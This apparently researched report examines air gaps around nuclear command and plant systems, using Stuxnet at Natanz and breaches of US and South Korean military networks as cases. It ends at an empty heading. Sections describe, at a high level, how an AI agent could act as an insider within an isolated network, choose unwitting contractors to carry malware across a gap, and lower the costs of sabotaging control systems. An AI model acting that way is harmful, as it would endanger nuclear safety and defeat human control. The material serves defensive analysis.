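# Air gaps around nuclear systems and the challenge of advanced AI

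## What an air gap is and which nuclear systems have one

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer network from all outside networks, so that data enters or leaves only when someone carries it. Armed forces and industrial operators use air gaps to protect machines whose failure or misuse would do serious harm, and nuclear weapons and nuclear plants are the best-known examples. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a Chatham House paper, points out that the first nuclear weapons systems date from a time when computers could do very little, and that their designers gave hardly any thought to malicious code. These systems have since gained digital parts, and isolation is now a standard reassurance that they can't be hacked. How well isolation protects a given machine against human attackers and highly capable AI depends on what exactly separates it from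 the outside and on what still gets across.

### Four kinds of separation

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference document for internet engineers, defines two systems as separated by an air gap if they have no physical connection and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. Shirey's example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. Read literally, the definition would include a computer with no cable but a working wireless card. Ben Wilson proposed the words "or wirelessly" to exclude such a computer, in a standards discussion that includes a reply by Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*. TechTarget's dictionary entry, *air gap (air gapping)*, rules out both physical and wireless connections.

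An air gap physically prevents a live session, in which someone outside sends a command, watches the result and tries again. It does not prevent a harmful file from entering on the same disk as a wanted one. A crossing is any event in which data, code, equipment or a person with access passes into or out of an isolated system, and every air-gapped system in use has crossings.

A closed network is less isolated than an air-gapped one. It has dedicated links and no intended connection to the internet, but it may cover a wide area and receive radio signals. It shuts out an attacker who has only an internet connection, unless someone has connected it to the internet by mistake. It gives much less protection against an attacker who can reach one of its cables, terminals or antennas.

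A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, says commercial products usually combine this hardware, which is physically unable to send anything back, with software that copies databases to the far side. (Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.) The protection depends on which way the diode points. If it points out of a plant, managers can read temperatures and pressures, but no command can come in through it. If it points inward, it prevents data from leaking out through it but still lets malware in.

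Isolation set in software depends on configuration, such as a firewall rule or a blocked internet connection on a shared machine. It doesn't physically prevent communication, because the cable is still there. NIST calls firewalls very flexible and says correct configuration is essential. That flexibility means an administrator's mistake, or an intruder who obtains the administrator's rights, can remove the separation without anyone touching a wire. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*, the main difference between a diode and a firewall is that nobody can reprogram a diode to carry data both ways.

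In everyday use, "air-gapped" describes all four arrangements, which is one reason so many supposedly air-gapped systems turn out to have connections. Another reason is cost. Older industrial systems ran without outside links, according to NIST, but operators now often connect the control network to the office network because they want remote maintenance, central data collection and cheaper shared infrastructure.

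### Why nobody can seal a command network

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, carry orders and manage nuclear forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, lists five functions of NC3 from the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and assessing an attack, planning, connecting the president with advisers for a decision, receiving and executing the president's orders, and directing the forces.

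All of this has to satisfy what planners call the always/never requirement. Weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. According to Hays, the official names for these two requirements are positive control and negative control.

The "always" and "never" requirements conflict. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that weapons ready to launch at a moment's notice are easier to launch by mistake, while weapons that are cut off from the command network and heavily safeguarded are easier for an enemy to destroy or neutralise in a crisis. Isolation helps mainly with "never". Complete isolation would defeat "always" because no launch order could reach the missile crew, and an adversary who knew this would have less to fear.

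So the network has to stay open to some traffic. Satellites and radars must report launches. Commanders must send instructions, and units in the field must receive them, check that they are genuine and, as Lindsay notes, report back on their condition. Before treating a warning as real, the United States looks for confirmation from at least two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and satellite. This safety rule protects against a single faulty or falsified sensor, but it also means that a warning centre needs more than one incoming stream of data.

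A submerged missile submarine comes closest to a sealed command post. Unal and Lewis write that it can receive messages by radio at very long wavelengths, but to reply the crew must surface or put up an antenna in shallow water. Yet they also report that if a launch order arrives at an unexpected time, US Navy procedure has the submarine surface and validate it, so protection against a false order depends on more communication.

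Modernisation is adding connections. Hays describes a move from analogue to digital components, which increases speed but creates new weaknesses in cyberspace and the radio spectrum. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and commanders across all the services includes NC3 integration as one of its five lines of effort. NC3 was already far from a single, isolated system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the Air Force alone, and adds that a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear systems or could do so.

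### How isolated each nuclear system is

The systems below are listed from most to least isolated. Governments do not publish such a ranking, so the order is a judgement based on how many standing links each system has and how many outsiders handle its parts. Most of the public information concerns the United States.

| System | Usual separation | What still has to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | No standing network link | Test equipment, unlocking codes, replacement parts |
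| Missile launch networks | Closed network | Orders, targeting data, updates, maintenance crews |
| Communications and warning systems | Closed networks with radio and satellite links | Live sensor data, intelligence, orders, status reports |
| Enrichment and power plants | Air gap or data diode around the controllers, ordinary office network beside them | Engineers' files, contractors' equipment, supplier updates |
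| Design and production networks | Mixed, with many outside firms | Drawings, bought-in chips and software, contractors' staff |

Warheads rank first because they stay disconnected throughout their service lives, but they still contain electronics. US weapons can carry a coded lock called a Permissive Action Link, and Unal and Lewis describe the code-management system that locks, unlocks and recodes weapons. Anyone who makes the chips or services the equipment might be able to gain access without using a network.

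There is some doubt about whether launch networks are air-gapped. The US Minuteman III force is the standard example of a closed launch network, but Unal and Lewis report a claim that its silos had internet-related weaknesses. They are openly sceptical about submarines, because a boat "claimed to be air-gapped" under water still comes into dock, where technicians attach digital equipment to test and repair it.

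The third and fourth places could reasonably be swapped. Counting only live incoming data, a plant behind an outward-pointing diode is better isolated than any warning centre, which must constantly receive satellite data. Plants rank lower because they depend on commercial equipment and civilian contractors, and usually have an adjacent office network. They also rely heavily on defending the network boundary. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) lists perimeter defences, detection of known attack signatures and air gaps as the main methods in use at nuclear facilities. Diodes have protected nuclear power plants for some time, according to CSIAC, a US defence information centre.

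Design and production networks are last in the table because so many firms share the work. Private companies do much of it in the United States and Britain, and Unal and Lewis list intrusions at General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin in 2010 and 2011. They also note that most countries buy computer chips on the world market. This makes supply-chain compromise possible, meaning that someone could tamper with hardware or software before it reaches the system that will use it. Such tampering could affect the weapons at the top of the table, because they contain parts made at this stage.

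### Three harms and three positions for an AI

"Hacking nuclear weapons" can mean causing their unauthorised use, disabling nuclear forces or stealing information. Unauthorised use, a launch or detonation that no legitimate authority ordered, is the most feared and would breach the "never" rule. Disabling forces so that missiles fail to respond, crews receive no orders or radars go blank would breach the "always" rule. Stealing information breaches neither rule immediately, but a stolen design or patrol schedule can make both of the other harms easier to cause later.

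Of these harms, espionage requires an attacker to get data out, while sabotage only requires getting something in. A diode that only lets data out therefore gives considerable protection against sabotage over the network but very little against espionage. Unauthorised use is the hardest to achieve, since an attacker would have to get in, defeat the authentication codes and the people who check them, and know the system in great detail, probably from an earlier theft.

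False warning does not fit the scheme well. A leader who believes a faked attack report may give a formally valid launch order. An attacker who faked such a report would not need access to a weapon or its launch network. Unal and Lewis treat reliance on false data as a possible cause of inadvertent launch.

AI could enter any of these stories from three positions, and isolation means something different in each.

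A human attacker can use advanced AI as a tool. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI in an adversary's hands could pose new threats to command and control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists stronger supply-chain attacks and new ways of disrupting command and control among the threats that government and laboratory groups are studying. Both papers describe possibilities rather than demonstrated attacks. The AI contributes skill and speed, while the attacker contributes money, motive and, where there is an air gap, someone to carry things across it.

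An AI agent might also act on its own from outside. Shanahan worries about agents that take initiative across systems and networks and are hard to predict or control. A real air gap is strongest against this threat, because the agent can't physically cross the gap and would need a person, a part or a file to carry it across. If the system is isolated only by its settings, the agent would need none of these.

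An AI model can also be inside the air gap. If an operator installs one on a closed network, for example to summarise intelligence, the gap no longer separates the model from the data. NIST defines an insider as an "entity" inside the security perimeter that has authorised access and uses it in ways that those who granted it did not approve. That wording would cover a model, although the term normally refers to people who do harm on purpose, by mistake or under someone else's influence. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but thought it almost certain that AI would spread into neighbouring systems. The first judgement seems a little generous given the March 2025 testimony, quoted by Hays, in which General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command spoke of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", with a human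 in the loop for decisions on nuclear use.

### A simple measure of reliability

Since every isolated system has crossings, it helps to have a rough way of adding them up. Let p be the probability that one crossing carries something harmful, and n the number of crossings in a year. A single crossing is clean with probability 1 − p. If the crossings are independent, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one harmful crossing in the year is

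1 − (1 − p)^n.

No public source gives real values for a nuclear site, so the numbers here are assumed. If there are 200 crossings a year, counting every drive, laptop, spare part and software update, and 1 in 10,000 carries something harmful, the yearly chance of at least one harmful crossing is about 2%. Over 30 years, a modest service life for nuclear equipment, the chance is about 45%. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance rises to about 18%, and a harmful crossing becomes nearly certain over 30 years. Keeping the 30-year chance below 1% with the same traffic would require a rate of about 1 in 600,000, which would be hard to achieve when people carry USB drives across the gap.

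When the result is small, it is approximately n times p, so halving the number of crossings reduces it about as much as halving the risk of each crossing.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that crossings are independent. If staff use one drive for all 200 crossings, and that drive has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being infected for the whole year, the yearly chance of trouble is 1 in 10,000, far below 2%, but if the drive is infected, all 200 crossings are harmful. A corrupted supplier update can likewise reach the main system and its backup together. This matters because redundancy, as Lindsay observes, is a defence used across the whole nuclear enterprise. He adds a second principle, varied equipment, so that one flaw does not affect every system. The risk per crossing, p, can also rise over the years while the site's record stays clean, because a determined attacker looks for the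 weakest crossing, learns from failure and tries again.

Code that enters an air-gapped network must also find the right machine and do the right thing there before it causes harm, normally with no one outside to correct it. Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010, spread indiscriminately but carried a payload for particular industrial systems, so most of the computers it entered were never its target. Lindsay argues that the difficulty of gaining covert control over NC3 "cannot be overstated", because almost every operation needs custom engineering and extensive intelligence about its target. The calculation can account for this by replacing p with p times q, where q is the chance that a harmful crossing leads to damage. If q is 1 in 100 (again an assumption), the probability in the first example falls from 2% to 0.02% a year, and from 45% to about 0.6% over 30 years.

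Much of the safety in that last figure comes from q being small, and q is small largely because the custom engineering is slow, specialised and expensive. An AI that could do this work cheaply would raise q even if the air gap did not change and no more drives were carried in.

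## Stuxnet at the Natanz enrichment plant

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of code that crossed an air gap and very probably damaged the equipment behind it. It was a family of malicious programs built to sabotage the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which reportedly code-named the operation Olympic Games, though neither government has formally claimed it. Security researchers analyzed the code, so its capabilities are fairly well established. How it got into the plant is much less certain, and the most detailed accounts are newspaper reports that rely largely on unnamed intelligence sources.

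### The target

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the lighter and heavier forms of uranium partly separate. Each machine separates only a little, so Natanz linked 164 of them into a "cascade" and grouped 18 cascades into a module. The machines were IR-1s, which *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces to an old European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole.

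IR-1 centrifuges broke often. Iran tolerated this because it could build them faster than they broke, and because a digital protection system closed valves around a failing centrifuge while the rest kept running. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, thinks Iran could not have sustained enrichment without that system. These conditions made sabotage easier, since computers controlled the conditions inside a fragile machine and another broken centrifuge would not surprise anyone at Natanz.

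*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that the plant's control systems had no internet connection and that Stuxnet therefore needed a removable drive to reach them.

### How the code got in

Stuxnet 0.5 is the earliest version recovered. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by the Symantec analysts McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the malware's control servers were registered in November 2005 and that a copy was submitted to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007. This version could spread only through the project files that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers. An infected file could travel on a USB stick or by email, but it infected a computer only if someone opened it there with the Siemens software. Langner infers that someone either installed the malware by hand, most likely on an engineer's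 portable computer, or passed on an infected file on a USB stick. Both methods required a way to reach the plant's own engineers.

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two accounts of the person who provided that route. In the first, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer. He entered Natanz several times as a technician and collected information about the centrifuge controls, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt their code. Around September 2007 he brought the code in on a USB stick. Four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch role to de Volkskrant.

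In 2024 the newspaper reported that the engineer was Dutch, not Iranian. *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (Dutch News, 2024) identifies him as Erik van Sabben, who died in a motorbike crash near his home in Dubai two years after the operation. The newspaper had spent two years on the story and spoken to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch services. The account of how the malware got in also changed. NL Times reported that van Sabben installed infected equipment, and the Dutch magazine Computable specified a water pump, adding that he probably did not know the details of what he was doing. Dutch politicians reportedly knew nothing about the operation. The title of *The Stuxnet Operation*, a commentary from Erasmus University Rotterdam, calls it "not plausible" that the services acted independently.

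The two accounts conflict over which man carried the code into the plant and what object he used. They agree that he had legitimate business there and carried it in for an intelligence service in 2007, which fits the date and limited spread of version 0.5. The water pump is harder to reconcile with that version, because a pump does not run Siemens engineering software and would presumably have needed to come with a computer, a drive or a controller. But McDonald and colleagues say that other versions existed which nobody has recovered, and one of those may have worked differently.

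By mid-2009 the attackers had switched to a version that spread by itself. Langner suspects they had lost their direct route to authorised staff. The evidence for this phase is much better, because each copy kept a record of the computers its predecessors had infected. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011, uses 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers struck these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, two of them more than once. At one organisation, the same USB stick infected three computers. At another, the first infection came 12 hours after the programmers had finished that version, if the computers' clocks were right.

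Symantec identified the five only by letters. The claim that they supplied industrial systems to nuclear facilities comes from the press, including NL Times in 2019. Langner likewise thinks the attackers targeted contractors because their security was weaker than the plant's, and that the contractors unknowingly carried the code inside on laptops and USB sticks. This last step into Natanz remains an inference. Symantec's analysts described their own scenario for how the code got in as speculation, and Albright and colleagues suggested that plant staff might have brought it in from infected personal computers.

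### Finding the centrifuges and hiding the damage

Symantec's analysts found that the later version of Stuxnet used four Microsoft Windows flaws for which no patch existed. Stuxnet is therefore famous for using four zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. At least one of the four was already public, since a security magazine had published the details in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft fixed it. Version 0.5 used no Windows flaws. On the industrial controllers, according to Langner, the attackers exploited legitimate product features instead of bugs. Suppliers do not rush to patch features, so an attacker can rely on those features for years.

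Both versions could infect many computers, but their sabotage code stayed inactive unless the equipment matched the intended target. Version 0.5 compared the layout in an engineer's project files with a stored description of a centrifuge plant, down to the number of machines at each stage of a cascade. The description matched what analysts knew of Natanz. The later version checked for a minimum number of motor power supplies of two particular makes, one Iranian and one Finnish.

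The two versions also attacked different things. Version 0.5 closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges and strained the rotors. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) notes that it closed valves in only six of a module's 18 cascades, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious. Langner also believes the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives without destroying them all at once, since mass destruction would have sent Iranian engineers looking for the cause.

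The later version drove the rotors about a third faster than normal for fifteen minutes and, about a month later, slowed them towards a standstill and brought them back up to speed. Rotors vibrate at certain speeds and may break each time they pass through them. It is unclear how far the real machines followed these commands. Albright and colleagues point out that the fifteen minutes may have run out before the rotors reached full speed, and that other safety systems may have protected some centrifuges.

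During the valve attack, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop, so the plant looked normal from the control room. The speed attack, according to Langner, simply suspended the normal control program, and any screen that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last ones. This method was cruder than the replay, and he thinks staff could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. Many retellings say the speed attack also used recorded data, which Langner considers a mistake. Gupta's *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare*, for instance, describes valve and speed changes in a single cycle with recorded data throughout. The air gap was no help once the attacks were under way, because the staff depended on readings from the controllers that the code had taken over.

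### Discovery in 2010

According to Zetter (2011), on 17 June 2010 Sergey Ulasen of the Belarusian antivirus firm VirusBlokAda read a report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. His firm reported the malware the same day. The operation had by then lasted a little over four and a half years, counting from the registration of the first control servers.

Symantec began to monitor traffic to the control servers on 20 July. By 29 September it had seen about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran. The count leaves out machines behind an air gap, where the real target was, because they could not reach the control servers. New infections in Iran disappeared from the data on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the connections.

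Langner thinks Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz when contractors took infected computers to their other clients, and that remote connections between trusted company networks carried the code abroad. Symantec's analysts also attribute the spread beyond the first five organisations to those organisations' work with partners. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller and later took the laptop online. He points out that an infected controller held only the sabotage code and could not have infected the laptop.

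The self-spreading version needed no spy at the plant, but its unusual behaviour made it much easier to recognise as malware. Version 0.5 lacked this behaviour, and the copy submitted in 2007 went unrecognised for about six years.

### What Iran lost

The usual figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who worked from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials close to the agency put normal breakage at up to 10% a year. At that rate the whole plant would lose just over 200 machines in three months, so replacing 1,000 in a short period was unusual. The worst problems were in one module, where Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades by February 2010.

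Nobody has proved that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. The IAEA did not know which motor power supplies Natanz used, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant had the two makes that the code checked for. They considered whether the centrifuges came from a bad batch, but that would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. They also found evidence for Stuxnet, as the normal motor frequency stored in the code almost exactly matched the IR-1's. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", but Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that his people had caught the virus before it could do harm. Langner also allows that the breakages could have had another cause. Stuxnet still seems the best explanation because the code matched the plant so closely.

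Even if Stuxnet broke all 1,000 centrifuges, Iran recovered quickly. Its output of low-enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing, though the plant later needed more raw gas for each unit of product. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes the institute where Albright worked, which concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the growth of the centrifuge programme but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

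Langner estimates a setback of two years. This fits the institute's finding only if the time was lost in installing machines and learning to run them well, rather than in building up the stockpile. The loss of machines would have mattered more if Iran was short of materials to replace them. According to Iran Times, the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. It had already deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, so losing another 1,000 would leave it enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more.

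### What the air gap cost the attackers

The attackers first needed detailed knowledge of the plant. Albright and colleagues observe that if Natanz was the target, the attackers had information about its equipment that the international inspectors lacked. They also had to keep their knowledge up to date, since Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade, which according to Langner would have made the valve attack useless. Some of this knowledge was publicly available. Langner expected the design to be beyond his reach, but he worked out much of it from Iranian television footage, which showed control-room screens and a presidential tour of the centrifuge hall.

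Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested the code on a working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. This is an inference from the complexity of the code, but a strong one, since a mistake might have made the attack ineffective or crashed a controller and alerted the staff. Symantec's analysts also assumed that the attackers had a test site with matching control equipment. They guessed that the programming took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers.

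Third, the attackers needed someone to carry the code inside, whether a recruited engineer, an unwitting contractor or a member of staff. The computers next to the centrifuges had no route to the control servers, so the attackers had to settle every decision in advance and put everything required to find the target, time the attack and carry it out into the code. They could update the code only if someone carried a new copy inside, where infected machines would pass it to one another. Langner adds that they had no technical means of calling off the attack once the code was on the controllers.

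Some of Stuxnet's cost was unrelated to the air gap. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and a saboteur who did not mind being noticed could save most of that money.

The attackers started with the few organisations whose machines were most likely to end up at the plant, whereas the rough formula for repeated crossings assumes that crossings happen by chance.

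### The dispute over its importance

Langner regards Stuxnet as proof that an air gap alone can't protect a valuable target. He considers isolation good in itself, but thinks anyone who recommended it as the remedy after 2010 had missed one of the case's most basic lessons. Authorized contractors will eventually connect their computers to the most sensitive equipment, and blocking network traffic doesn't prevent that.

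*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same events. It argues that turning code into a weapon is so complicated that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assume. Cyber weapons therefore slightly increase the advantage of strong states and do little to help weak ones. Lindsay later debated the subject in *A Cyber Disagreement* with Lucas Kello, who had written of a "cyber revolution" and its dangers for statecraft. The institute's 2011 findings support Lindsay's view that attack is difficult, since it took the limited damage as a sign that destroying centrifuges by cyber attack is harder than people think.

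Langner has a good reply for ordinary industry. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who understands one site understands much of the next, and the same code can work at many of them. An attacker who gave up Stuxnet's precision and concealment to hit many sites would not need the resources of a state. But Langner also calls it unreasonable to expect an attack as sophisticated as Stuxnet on a similar one-of-a-kind American target in peacetime, and he says criminals and terrorists could not obtain a test plant like the one Stuxnet required.

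Langner and Lindsay therefore disagree less than they seem to. Langner is right that the air gap did not keep the code out, and Lindsay is right that getting it in was only part of the work. Lindsay's argument is strongest for nuclear weapons systems, whose equipment is rare, secret and difficult to copy for a rehearsal. A nuclear power plant with commercial controllers is closer to the ordinary industry Langner describes.

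Lindsay has since reframed the case. The announcement of his talk at the Hertie School presents Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns rather than a single act of cyber war. Recent research fits this view. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that the security firm SentinelOne had analysed Fast16, malware from 2005 that secretly altered the results of high-precision calculation software. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says the attackers used it against Iran years before Stuxnet. If so, sabotaging Iran's programme cost more than Stuxnet alone, and the attackers had more than one chance to learn about their target.

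### Which costs AI could lower

All of this happened before capable AI models existed, so Lindsay's argument depends on costs that may now be falling. The table gives a judgement on each of the attackers' needs.

| What the attacker needs | Where a capable AI could help | What it could not supply by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the plant | Reading manuals, leaked files and footage quickly | Plant data that nobody has leaked or stolen |
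| Code for the controllers | Finding flaws, writing and checking programs | Proof that the code works on the real machines |
| Rehearsal | Simulations that reduce the number of physical tests | Centrifuges, gas and matching controllers |
| A carrier | Choosing contractors and infecting their online computers | Someone to walk through the gate |
| Decisions without a link home | Adjusting to unexpected equipment | A computer inside the plant able to run the model |

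The best evidence concerns knowledge of equipment. Ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports that the Israeli security firm Claroty used AI to reproduce about six months of its research on industrial cooling systems in 28 minutes with modest computing power. The result needs some caution because Claroty sells protection for industrial systems, its staff already knew that the problem had a solution, and commercial cooling equipment is much easier to study than a secret enrichment plant. It still suggests that the specialised analysis behind an industrial attack may soon take only hours where manuals and sample equipment are available.

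Sabin (2026) reported in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that researchers had found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. Ynet adds that an attack attributed to Iran's Revolutionary Guards hit more than 700 French businesses in October 2026, knocking out cooling systems and causing fires. Langner predicted this kind of attack, on many ordinary sites at once, in 2013. It is still unclear how much AI contributed to the French attack.

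AI also seems to be making zero-day exploits easier to develop. Blaze Media's *A secret bot army is phishing, scamming, and sabotaging our lives*, an opinion piece, cites a May 2026 report in which Google's threat researchers described what they believed was the first zero-day exploit developed with AI assistance. This may matter less for a target like Natanz, because Stuxnet 0.5 needed no Windows flaws.

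For a state, programming was probably not the main expense. Five to ten developers working for six months is two and a half to five person-years of work, which a large intelligence agency can easily afford. Langner says the attackers needed the resources of a state for intelligence, infiltration and above all testing. If he is right, an AI that wrote the code for free would save the makers of a second Stuxnet little. It would help a group with a willing insider but no engineers much more, because such a group can't mount the attack without that skill.

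Malware needs a human carrier to cross an air gap, but this protects a plant less than one might hope. The attackers of 2009 apparently did not need to recruit anyone inside Natanz. They infected organisations that had contact with the outside world and relied on normal business to carry the malware into the plant. An AI working online could in principle do the same, and the person who connected the laptop at Natanz would not need to know that an AI had chosen them.

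Changes at the plant would be harder to handle. A fixed program stops working when the operator rearranges the cascades, but a model might recognise the new layout and adjust. To do so, it would have to run on the plant's computers without a connection to the attackers. It would also have to predict how real rotors would respond, perhaps without earlier test results, and a wrong prediction could crash a controller and prompt engineers to investigate.

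## Military networks crossed by their own users

Stuxnet's makers needed someone with legitimate access to Natanz to carry their code inside. Users also compromised the isolation of three other sensitive networks: the US military's classified systems in 2008, the National Security Agency's (NSA) network in 2012 and 2013, and South Korea's military intranet in 2016. Only Edward Snowden, at the NSA, did so on purpose. As closed networks, all three were somewhat less isolated than the computers beside the Iranian centrifuges.

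### The infected drive of 2008

In 2008 someone at a US base in the Middle East put an infected flash drive into a military laptop. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, made this public two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. ITPro's *Infected USB caused biggest US military breach ever* quotes him as writing that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on the drive, and that it loaded itself onto a Central Command network. The code, which security researchers call Agent.btz, then spread unnoticed through unclassified and classified systems.

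Lynn told an audience in New York that the code reached the classified network when someone used a thumb drive to move data there from the unclassified one. CHDS, a homeland security centre at the US Naval Postgraduate School, quotes him as saying that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Netsurion, a security company, describes the code as a variant of an existing worm that copies itself from a drive to a computer and from that computer to the next drive, so staff spread it just by moving files.

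Nobody has published the date of the first infection, so it is unclear how long the code went undetected. Ellen Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post* in 2011 that NSA analysts caught it in October 2008, when they noticed a signal from inside the classified network that was meant for the code's makers. The known damage is mostly the work of removing the code, which took nearly 14 months according to Netsurion. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever, but the Associated Press (2010) quotes him as saying only that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", not that any was stolen.

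The Pentagon banned thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 to February 2010. Brookings reports that it also sped up the installation of software that watches each computer for threats, made security training and updates compulsory, and set up Cyber Command. The same article describes insiders who doubt that a foreign spy agency was behind the worm. The reforms did not depend on who wrote the worm, since a criminal's worm would have crossed on the same drive.

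The ban reduced crossings through one route but left others open. While it was in force, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified reports onto a rewritable CD.

### Snowden and the NSA

Snowden worked for contractors as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. Administrators need wide access and routinely move large numbers of files, so his copying looked like routine work. According to the House intelligence committee's 2016 review, he began bulk copying in the summer of 2012. He left for Hong Kong about ten months later, in May 2013, and the first newspaper stories appeared on 5 June. The agency began to understand what he had taken only after he left.

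At least one colleague helped Snowden without knowing it. In February 2014 NBC News reported on an NSA memo to Congress about a civilian employee who had typed his password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request. According to the memo, Snowden captured the password and used it to reach material that his own account could not open. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, he influenced another insider who had passed the same vetting as everyone else in the building.

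The committee says that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programmes unrelated to anyone's privacy. His defenders reject counts that high, and there is no public inventory to check them against.

In June 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for its administrators. In August he said it would replace about 90% of them with automation. But a 2016 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not meaningfully cut the number of people with privileged access and had not fully applied two-person controls to its server rooms, as Charlie Savage reported in the *New York Times* in 2017.

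### The forgotten connector in South Korea

In 2008 a spokesman for South Korea's defence ministry told reporters that the ministry's intranet was not connected to the outside web, "so that outsiders can't approach the internal network through the Internet" (The Korea Times, 2008). The following year an officer switched a military computer from the intranet to the internet and forgot to remove a USB device. According to Army Technology, hackers took an 11-page summary of plans for a war on the peninsula.

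The 2016 breach began with the company that supplied the ministry's antivirus software. Hackers entered the supplier's network in 2015, according to the *New York Times* report in Protothema's *North Korean hackers stole US*. Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies* reports that military prosecutors concluded the hackers studied the supplier's certificates and source code, then broke into the server that distributed antivirus software to the ministry's internet-connected computers. In August 2016 they used that server to infect those computers.

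The intranet should still have been out of reach, but Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament's defence committee, said that a connector joining it to the internet had been left in place after maintenance work. He called this "a simple mistake", according to the South China Morning Post's *Hackers stole US battle plans* (2017). The malware passed through this link at the ministry's main data centre. It infected 3,200 computers, including 700 on the intranet and one belonging to the defence minister.

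The ministry found the malware in September, about a month after it arrived but more than eight months after the hackers had entered the supplier. In October a lawmaker still thought the hackers had taken nothing sensitive from the intranet, because it had no direct connection to the affected server, according to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*. The ministry confirmed the loss of classified material in December (Stars and Stripes, 2016). Ten months later, Rhee put the theft at 235 gigabytes, including parts of the joint US and South Korean war plans, among them a plan to kill the North Korean leader. A loss of this kind matters to two allies planning against a nuclear-armed neighbour, even though the hackers reached no weapons. Choe (2017), in *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean War Plans, Lawmaker Says*, adds that the military still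 could not catalogue nearly 80% of the data. The ministry would not confirm Rhee's account, and North Korea denied the attack.

The ministry blamed "administrative carelessness and violation of regulation", according to Softpedia, so a rule against the connection already existed. Public accounts describe no new rule as definite as the American ban on drives. The government sued the network contractor and the antivirus supplier for 5 billion won, accusing them of joining the two networks and of failing to report the hack after the police had told them about it, but it lost in 2020. *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security* (Kim and Park, 2017), whose first author worked at army headquarters, urged the armed forces to stop blindly trusting the internal network, to tighten control wherever it meets the internet, and to supervise outside contractors more closely.

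### What the known malware has in common

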